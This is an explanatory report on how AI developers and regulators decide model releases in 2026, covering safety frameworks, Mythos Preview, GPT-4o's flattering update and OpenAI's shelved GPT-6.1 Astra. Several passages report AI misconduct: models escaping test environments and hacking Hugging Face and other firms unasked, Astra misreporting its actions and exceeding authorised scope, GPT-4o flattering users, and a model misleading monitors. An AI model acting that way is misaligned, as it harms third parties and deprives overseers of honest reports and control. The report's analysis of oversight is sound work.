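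The EU ban covers more than "nudification" apps, whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs. Kitson (2026) explains in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* that general image and video generators can stay on the market only if they have adequate technical safeguards against such use. These safeguards include filtering content, blocking requests and reviewing reports of abuse, according to UA.News' *EU bans non-consensual intimate deepfakes*. Developers must therefore address this risk before release, whereas X added its main blocks two weeks after the flood of images began.

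Breaking the rule can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. In the earlier worked example, this penalty raises the share of the harm that the developer bears, at least if the authorities catch the developer. Companies with large European businesses have the most to lose. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, told Entrevue that the law should at least force large companies to think harder about safeguards. Someone running an anonymous website from outside the EU has much less to fear, and so does someone who has already downloaded an open-weight model and removed its filter.

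Enforcement started slowly. On the ban's first day, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still reachable, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed authorities to enforce the Act, 15 months after the deadline. The Commission began with the companies that help people find such tools. It asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping them out of app stores, search results and social networks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines for applying the ban were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

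## How does a company decide whether a model may be released?

The European ban on undressing tools covers one specific harm. For most of the worst things a frontier model might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company that built it decides whether it is safe enough to release, mostly by rules the company wrote itself. Developers publish these rules as safety frameworks. A framework lists dangerous abilities and sets a capability threshold for each, the level at which the company must add stronger safeguards or stop. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists twelve developers that have one.

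### One model's path to a decision

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview has a chapter on how the company decided whether to release the model. A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, but it still ran and published the full set of tests.

Anthropic first had to decide whether its own staff could use the model. Early signs in training suggested it would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company spent 24 hours checking an early version for behaviour that might damage its internal systems. The model passed, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the card came out.

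Anthropic tests for dangerous abilities in several snapshots of a model, which are copies saved at different points in training. It also tests a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide the model's abilities. For each automated test of chemical and biological knowledge, it reports the highest score from any version. Anthropic can't run slower tests on every version. For Mythos Preview, experts tried to get dangerous help from an earlier snapshot, and Anthropic used the automated scores to argue that the final model had similar abilities.

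The company then compared the results with its thresholds, two of which cover chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached it, and applied the stronger safeguards anyway. The higher threshold covers helping skilled teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach this threshold, partly because of an uplift trial, which tests how much a model adds to what people can already do. Biology PhD graduates tried to plan a catastrophe, and all their plans had critical flaws, whereas experts could consistently produce plans that were largely feasible.

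Another threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches it if it could replace all the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and makes training three times as efficient, progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double the rate, one year would bring two normal years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic attributed this to causes other than AI doing the research and judged that the model had not reached the threshold, though with less confidence than for any previous model. Outsiders can see the jump in test scores but can't check Anthropic's explanation without seeing how the company built the model.

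Because Mythos Preview might have reached the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic added safeguard classifiers and limited who could get an exemption from them. To test such safeguards, companies have staff and hired experts look for jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get past them, and pay bug bounties to outsiders who find one. Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government bodies, who examined its abilities in hacking, weapons and manipulation, and the risk of people losing control of it.

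Specialists wrote up the findings and colleagues criticised them. The file then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of applying the framework, who made the final decision about risk.

Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software, for which the company's framework has no threshold. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the framework had not required this decision, so it could have released the model without breaking its own rules. It had found the risk of catastrophe low, and thought that the risk from new biological weapons would have stayed low even if anyone could use the model.

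Anthropic acknowledges in the card that some of its evidence was weak. Mythos Preview did so well on many of the most objective tests that they could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic relied instead on trends in performance and on reports from staff, which it called "inherently subjective". Late in the process, it also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities.

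Companies continue to assess models after launch. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering all its public models every three to six months and say where its safeguards have changed since the last report. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for new assessments when incidents show that the old ones were wrong.

### Three companies' rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model is "High" in one of these areas if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reviews the evidence and advises the company's leadership. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness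 Framework* (2025) introduced separate reports on a model's abilities and its safeguards to inform these decisions.

OpenAI has been rewriting this framework since the summer of 2026. In July, models it was testing for hacking ability escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave both as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

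The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. The most concrete new rule requires OpenAI to monitor every token (a word or part of a word) during its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing power they need. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest full version of the framework OpenAI has published, so outsiders know some of the new practices but not the complete rules.

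Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. It sets an "alert threshold" below each one to give staff time to prepare safeguards before a model reaches the critical level. If a model reaches that level, the company must write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a particular use, before releasing it widely.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
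|---|---|---|---|
| Latest published rules | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025, with a rewrite announced in August 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
| What triggers a hold | Executives judge the risk too high; firm promises to delay apply in only two situations | A High or Critical model lacks adequate safeguards | A model reaches a critical level and reviewers find the remaining risk unacceptable |
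| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | The board, whose safety committee oversees the process | The framework names nobody |
| Can a rival's release permit weaker safeguards? | Yes, with extra analysis and approval | Yes, under published conditions | Yes, as one factor in judging risk |

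In ordinary cases, Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report before informing the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the company's directors. Directors can still object or replace the chief executive. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. Google DeepMind's rules are the vaguest on this point because they don't make clear whether the "governance function" is a committee of safety specialists or the managers responsible for selling the model. A reviewer in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* called the section on governance thin and complained that the framework relies on internal judgement.

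The frameworks also differ on what counts as dangerous. OpenAI removed mass manipulation from its list of dangers in 2025 and left it to other policies, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, though it calls the threshold exploratory. A very persuasive writing model could therefore need a safety case at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

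All three companies' rules include a version of the replaceability argument, so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model with weak safeguards can count in favour of releasing their own. OpenAI sets the clearest conditions. It must confirm what the rival has done, judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

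The last condition matters most. Suppose one company's filters block 99% of dangerous requests and another's block 90%. If both companies followed OpenAI's rule, the first could drop to 91%, but the second could not then cite the first to justify going lower. Without that condition, the second could drop to 85%, the first could follow, and each could truthfully say it had added little to the existing danger. Google DeepMind's framework has no equivalent condition, though its reviewers must still find the remaining risk acceptable.

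Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses both how much its models add to the risk from other companies' models and how much risk the world would face if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. If the second risk is high and Anthropic still wants to release a model because its rivals are no better, it must publish a comparison with them and explain what good the release would do. This usefully makes its reasoning public, but the company could still be wrong about its rivals.

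### The pledge that Anthropic removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time, regardless of what other companies did.

The third version of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge. Anthropic argued that the danger depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would determine how fast AI advanced. It added that the developer that paused would fall behind and lose the ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic admitted that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

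Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then delay until its own are at least as good.

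The promises do not cover the racing scenario that worried people most, in which several companies are close together and some are careless. They also require less sacrifice than restraint in a close race would, because a company well ahead of its rivals loses less by waiting. "Highly capable" refers only to the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but could not automate research would not trigger either promise, though Anthropic plans to put strong filters on any such model.

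Anthropic may have been more honest in withdrawing the pledge before it came under pressure, because a promise that a company would break under pressure misleads everyone who relies on it. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. But the old pledge gave employees and critics a clear standard to hold the company to, and it is much harder to show that a company did not consider a pause strongly enough.

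### GPT-4o and the flattering update

Frameworks deal with catastrophes, but companies make far more decisions about ordinary updates. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users noticed that it flattered them excessively. It praised silly business plans and congratulated a person who claimed to have stopped taking psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

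OpenAI published an unusually detailed explanation. The company had made several changes at once, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked helpful by itself, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If it counts for 60%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68, so training pushes the model towards it.

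OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results looked good, and users seemed to like the update in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery, so the only evidence against the update was these testers' impression. The company relied on the favourable test results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

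The A/B test was poor evidence on this question because it shared the fault of the training. Both measured whether people liked an answer at the time, and people like being flattered. More users would have made the result more precise without making it any more informative. OpenAI promised afterwards to treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence came from testers' impressions. The company could withdraw the update quickly because it hosted the model and still had the previous version. (Many users became strongly attached to GPT-4o, which made withdrawing the whole model much harder later.)

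### GPT-6.1 Astra and the release that didn't happen

OpenAI faced a similar decision in September 2026 and chose differently. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that it had shelved the model. Internal tests had shown that the model was worse than its predecessor at being honest about its own actions and at staying within the scope that people had authorised.

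These faults are worse in combination. Models like Astra work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent asked to repair one of a company's programs might also change the security settings of another. If it reports this, someone can undo the change, but if it claims to have changed only the first program, the company may not find out until something goes wrong. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had good reason to take both faults seriously.

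OpenAI gave favourable measurements of GPT-4o more weight than a warning it had no way to measure. It did have tests for the relevant behaviour in GPT-6.1 Astra, and bad results were enough for it to stop the release, although the model was presumably better than its predecessor at many tasks that customers would pay for. The decisions may have differed partly because OpenAI had learned to test for more things.

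But the circumstances had also changed. OpenAI had begun releasing the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to customers earlier in September, so it still had a strong product to sell while it held back the improved model. Regulators and reporters were also watching the company after the summer's incidents. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will delay a model when tests show a clear fault and the delay would do little harm to its business, but weaker evidence of what it would do if a rival had just taken the lead.

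OpenAI does release some dangerous models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in hacking and released it with stronger safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that in November the company released GPT-6 Cyber, which has the same rating, to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, not because of its abilities alone.

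### Companies marking their own work

Critics object that the company sets and applies its own tests, can change them when they become inconvenient, and loses money every week it delays a release. There is some evidence for each of these points.

OpenAI's tests left much room for interpretation. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* thought the company's ideas for preventing misuse were sensible but found it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. There was also a dispute over how OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for hacking ability. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI released the model in February 2026 without the protections against misbehaviour that the framework required. OpenAI replied that it needed these only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.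 Fortune (2026) pointed out that the models that attacked Hugging Face reportedly worked on their own for days, which would seem to meet the requirement even as OpenAI interpreted it.

A company can change its own test, as Anthropic did with its higher threshold for biological weapons. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic acknowledged that on a very literal reading of its rules, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to people who might make new weapons, simply by making them more productive. It said it would probably rewrite the rule to match what it had meant, and did so in May 2026. A model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists. The old wording was too loose, and Anthropic disclosed both the problem and the change. But a company that wanted to keep selling its models would have made the same change, so outsiders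 can't infer much about Anthropic's motives from it.

Commercial pressure can also affect how much time and staff the tests get. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the month before. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

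Companies usually answer that they publish what they find. System cards make it harder to hide a bad result, and most of what critics know about Anthropic's doubts over Mythos Preview comes from Anthropic. Readers can also compare a card with the company's framework and complain when the two don't match. But the company chooses what to include, and it normally publishes the card at launch, after it has decided to release the model. Publication is therefore more likely to embarrass a company about a model it has already released than to stop it from releasing another.

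A safety case requires a company to argue from evidence that a model is safe enough to release. Under a simple threshold, by contrast, the company may release a model unless its tests reveal a dangerous ability, so a poor test makes release easier. In its February 2026 Risk Report, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. Its four main claims were that experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, that tests had found none, that the model could not have cheated on those tests, and that it had limited ability to reason in secret. The report then examined eight ways sabotage might still happen.

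Setting out the argument like this lets a critic attack each step. It can also show that several reassuring claims add up to less reassurance than they seem to. If a conclusion needs four independent claims to be true and each is 95% likely, the chance that all four hold is

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

so the conclusion could fail almost one time in five.

OpenAI now uses safety cases too. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by staff, and again before it reaches the public. The company relies on four layers of protection, so that if one fails, another may still prevent the harm. If each layer missed one attack in ten, independently of the others, only one attack in 10,000 would get through all four. But a capable model might find a single trick that defeats several layers, such as misleading the monitor about what it is doing, and then the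 layers would not fail independently. A good safety case would have to address this possibility, and at all three companies someone inside the company still decides whether it does.

Outside reviewers could address this part of the criticism more directly. Anthropic's framework requires them to have no financial interest in the company, lets them publish their disagreements, and gives the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve them. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request a review. But a full public review is required only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, a rule that would not have applied to Mythos Preview. Reviewers may take 30 days to comment, and they normally receive the report after the chief executive has approved it.

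Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work inside a company and see its models and test results before a decision, would start earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having them, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. An evaluator with enough access could check claims that readers of a system card have to take on trust, such as Anthropic's explanation for Mythos Preview's rapid improvement. Embedding evaluators therefore does more than the other proposals to address the concern that companies apply their own tests.

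Embedding evaluators in a company does less to change who decides on a release. The evaluators can warn managers, and perhaps the public, but the promises did not include the power to block a release. Evaluators who want to keep their access may also soften their criticism, as researchers who depended on OpenAI for early versions of GPT-2 might have. A legally required audit would at least prevent a company from dismissing the evaluators.

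## What happens when the strongest models go only to selected users?

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public but gave access to more than fifty organisations it chose. Over the following months, Anthropic and OpenAI made similar arrangements for other models. How well limited access works depends on which users the developer picks and how much control it keeps over what they do.

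### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. In tests, it found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic pointed out that this skill is as useful to criminals breaking into software as to the people repairing it. The argument for giving defenders the model first is that once they repair a flaw, no attacker can use it.

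Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. All of them could use the model only for cybersecurity work. It cost $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. Split evenly among about 50 organisations, that is up to $2 million each, enough for 16 billion tokens of output. Anthropic also promised $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

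Outsiders could check some of Anthropic's claims. An Anthropic researcher had described a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD as 27 years old. Willison, a software developer, found the repair, dated 25 March 2026, in OpenBSD's public records, and the code around it was 27 years old (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*).

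Willison also quoted maintainers of widely used software. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that AI-written reports of security flaws had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. Daniel Stenberg, who runs the data-transfer tool curl, said he was spending hours a day on them. These comments support Anthropic's claim that AI can find serious flaws. But most of those reports presumably came from models that anyone could use, so the public already had some of this ability.

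Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with its successor, Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181. If that test is representative, the new model's advantage was more in exploiting flaws than in finding them, which strengthens the case for caution. Willison accepted the restriction as a reasonable trade-off.

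### One model, two products

On 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic launched a stronger model as Claude Fable 5 for everyone and as Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two versions share the same underlying model and differ only in which safeguard classifiers Anthropic applies to a customer's requests. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview.

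| Users | Requests about hacking | Requests about biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| General public (Fable 5) | An older model answers | An older model answers most of them |
| Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) | The full model answers | As for the general public |
| Selected biology researchers (planned at launch) | As for the general public | The full model answers |

Each selected group gets the one dangerous ability that it has a professional reason to use. Unlike Microsoft with DialoGPT, Anthropic can limit its release this way because the model stays on its servers. But only the filters separate the public product from the restricted one, so anyone who got past all of them would have Mythos 5.

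When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and Anthropic tells the user. The classifiers cover hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts to distil the model.

The biology filter is especially broad. Anthropic had long blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, its newest models outperformed AI models built specifically for protein work at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. That skill is useful for treating disease, but a similar one could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 quickly with an overly broad filter rather than wait for a precise one.

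Anthropic set some limits on Fable 5 because it expected more demand than its computers could serve, not because of danger. It included the model in ordinary subscriptions only until 22 June and planned to charge extra after that.

### The safety margin

No classifier can sort requests perfectly. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a range from clearly harmless requests, through ambiguous ones that either a defender or an attacker might make, to clearly harmful ones. The company blocks the harmful and ambiguous requests, and also deliberately blocks some that are probably harmless but close to the boundary. It calls this additional blocked range the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

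A wide margin lets fewer harmful requests through by mistake. It also limits what a person gains by getting slightly past the filter, since the requests that the filter only just blocks are probably harmless.

In an invented example, users make 10,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 95 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 harmful requests and 1,500 harmless ones. The wide margin stops four more harmful requests but blocks 1,200 more harmless ones, or 300 for each extra harmful request stopped. It is worth using if a harmful request does more than 300 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one. That is obviously true of a request that helps someone attack a power grid, but probably not of a request for something the attacker could have looked up.

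Passing a request to an older model disrupts users less than refusing it would, so Anthropic can set its filters more cautiously. At launch, the company reported that the filters were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varies widely, from people drafting letters, who will hardly ever notice the filters, to biologists, who will run into them constantly.

Within three weeks, Amazon researchers found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the American government's response took the model offline until 1 July. Anthropic's tests found that several weaker models, some of them from other companies, could do everything in Amazon's report, so by its account the bypass added little risk. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. A company that has just had a public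 failure has good reason to make its safeguards stricter even when little was at stake, because reporters and officials notice a bypass more than interruptions to thousands of programmers' work.

Anthropic has begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which could help companies resist this pressure. The scale would score a bypass by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily other people could find it. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first criterion.

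The filters did fairly well in testing before launch. Outsiders whom Anthropic had offered rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a method of bypassing them that worked across a wide range of dangerous requests. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every such method, so it aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch people who use them.

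### GPT-6 Astra's restricted functions

OpenAI divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. It began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and planned to widen that group and relax some of the limits through its Daybreak programme. GPT-6 Cyber, the version for vetted customers, followed in November.

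Restricting a model to trustworthy users addresses the risk that someone will ask it to do harm, but does much less to prevent harm the model does unasked. The Next Web reported in September that the AI Security Institute had tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's hacking classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a complete supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets by tampering with software they rely on. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3% of runs.

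These were simulations, and OpenAI has other safeguards besides the classifiers. But the most trusted users also have the fewest filters. A bank's security team might, with good intentions, start a task that ends up damaging one of the bank's suppliers. For such users, monitoring the model's actions is at least as important as vetting the users themselves.

### Publishing the work and keeping the model

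A company can also share what a model produces without giving anyone access to the model. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It had used the same model for its claim a month earlier about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Publishing a model's output doesn't count as releasing the model, but it gives outsiders some of the benefit with almost no risk of misuse.

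Mathematics suits this approach because readers can check a proof without the AI that wrote it. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Anyone can repeat that check, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. Experts have to check the other manuscripts, which OpenAI warned could contain errors. Checking 722 manuscripts at a week each would take one specialist about 14 years, so the formal proofs save a lot of work.

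One of the most ambitious results is a claimed proof of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, for a special family of objects known as CM abelian varieties. OpenAI published the manuscript, but that doesn't make the result an established theorem. The Next Web reported that this manuscript had not followed the standard procedure.

This approach works less well where checking is slow. Anthropic reported that in blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of its earlier models about 80% of the time. Testing whether the hypotheses are right takes experiments, and an independent laboratory's experiments did support one of them, about a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. Publishing only the output also lets the company choose the questions and which answers the public sees, so readers of 722 successful manuscripts can't tell how many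 attempts failed.

### Four measures from November 2026

Anthropic disclosed more restrictions on 30 November 2026, eleven days after its shares began trading. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary measures as first steps towards rules he wanted Congress to impose on every developer. Four of the measures hold a model back, each at a different stage.

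| Measure | What has to wait | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | New frontier models that the public would otherwise get | The classifiers against misuse are not good enough for stronger models | When they are |
| Limited internal use | Full use of one frontier model by Anthropic's staff | Need for more testing and stronger monitoring | When both are in place |
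| Delayed pretraining | The first and main stage of training for the next model | Protecting the weights from theft and improving the model's behaviour | January 2027 at the earliest |
| 14-day wait | Use of a new model in research on stronger ones | Slowing AI's improvement of itself | Two weeks after training each model that "advances the frontier" |

Press reports often confused the release pause with the six-week delay in training. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quoted Amodei accurately on the release pause and the limits on internal use, but said the pause would last six weeks. Scripps News distinguished the two. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to train, so they can't be the length of the release pause. If Anthropic meets its January date, it will start training the new model then, not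 release it to the public.

No security incident prompted Anthropic's training delay, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work. It has also set up restricted groups of computers for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January.

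The 14-day wait slows Anthropic's research less than it might seem to, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20% faster, two weeks without it loses 0.2 × 14 = 2.8 days of work at the old pace. CAND's *Anthropic tuyên bố tạm dừng phát hành các mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese report, gives another of Amodei's reasons for the wait: researchers can learn how a model behaves before they use it to help build its successor. That may be worth more than the small loss of speed. Anthropic calls the rule experimental and could drop it as easily as it dropped its earlier pledge to pause.

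Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such measures, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He wrote that when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, they tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He admitted that this works best for a leading company, which also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic therefore draws others into two races, one towards safer practices and the other towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are badly inadequate.

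### Is withholding a kind of marketing?

Since OpenAI held back GPT-2, people have suspected companies of restricting models for publicity. Willison supported the restriction on Mythos Preview but also said that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". The free credits can also serve a commercial purpose, because they get the largest software buyers used to working with Claude. They cost Anthropic less than $100 million if its prices include any profit. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the November measures, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

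One day's share price is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to other news too. But if investors do reward delay, delaying is a weaker costly signal than Amodei's phrase "costly delays" suggests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, noted that the announcement came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates the company had once counted as allies, so Anthropic had some reason to want to look careful.

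It is also hard to judge how much Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos Preview. It gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model. But when it began selling a model of that class in June, it doubted that it had enough computing power to keep the model in ordinary subscriptions. It might not have been able to serve many more customers in April, in which case it gave up less than it appears.

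The better reply to the charge of marketing is that outsiders could see the danger was real. OpenBSD's developers would not have repaired a flaw that didn't exist. A company can profit from its caution and still be right to be cautious, so evidence about the model matters more than evidence about the company's motive. That evidence has to be specific, though. A company that only called its model frightening, and gave outsiders no way to check, would deserve much less trust.

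### Who gets chosen

Ten of the eleven launch partners are large American companies, and the eleventh is the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. After the interruption in June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 first to American organisations that the government had approved, while partners abroad waited. A small software company in Kenya or a hospital in Portugal had no comparable way to find flaws in its systems, although criminals might attack it just as readily.

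But the partners' software runs almost everywhere. When Microsoft fixes Windows, the hospital in Portugal gets the fix without having access to the model. Giving access to the makers of the most widely used programs probably protects more people than assigning the same number of places by lottery.

This works for shared software but not for anything an organisation wrote itself. It also burdens volunteers. Much of the world's software depends on open-source programs whose maintainers, like Stenberg, already struggle to read all the reports they receive, and big companies with a stronger model will send them more. Mythos Preview can write repairs as well as find flaws, which should help, but someone still has to review them. Anthropic's $4 million in donations is small compared with the $100 million in credits.

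Admitting more users has its own price. Suppose that each selected organisation has a 1% chance each year of letting an account fall into the wrong hands. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With 500 organisations, it is over 99%. Such a leak is far less serious than a leak of the weights, because Anthropic can close a stolen account once it notices. But this risk is a reason a developer might want to keep the group small.

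Publishing the criteria and letting anyone apply would be fairer. Anthropic said in June that it planned a programme through which security organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner", and a separate one for biologists. Applicants and existing partners would still depend on the company's judgement, and partners might soften their criticism as a result. Amazon's report on Fable 5 is evidence against this concern, because Amazon was a launch partner and its finding was very inconvenient for Anthropic. A university laboratory with less bargaining power might have been more reluctant to report it.

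### Models that stay inside

A model withheld from the public can still do damage while its developer is testing it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such cases from 2026. The best known is the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 of its own test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. In August, Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company after an outside testing firm mistakenly gave the model internet access. Google disclosed in September, and only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked, that its Gemini model had got into three companies during a test in May.

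Three organisations in 141,000 runs is a low rate, but frontier developers run very many tests, and the organisations harmed were not customers and had not consented. The four-month gap in Google's case also suggests that outsiders may learn of such incidents late or never.

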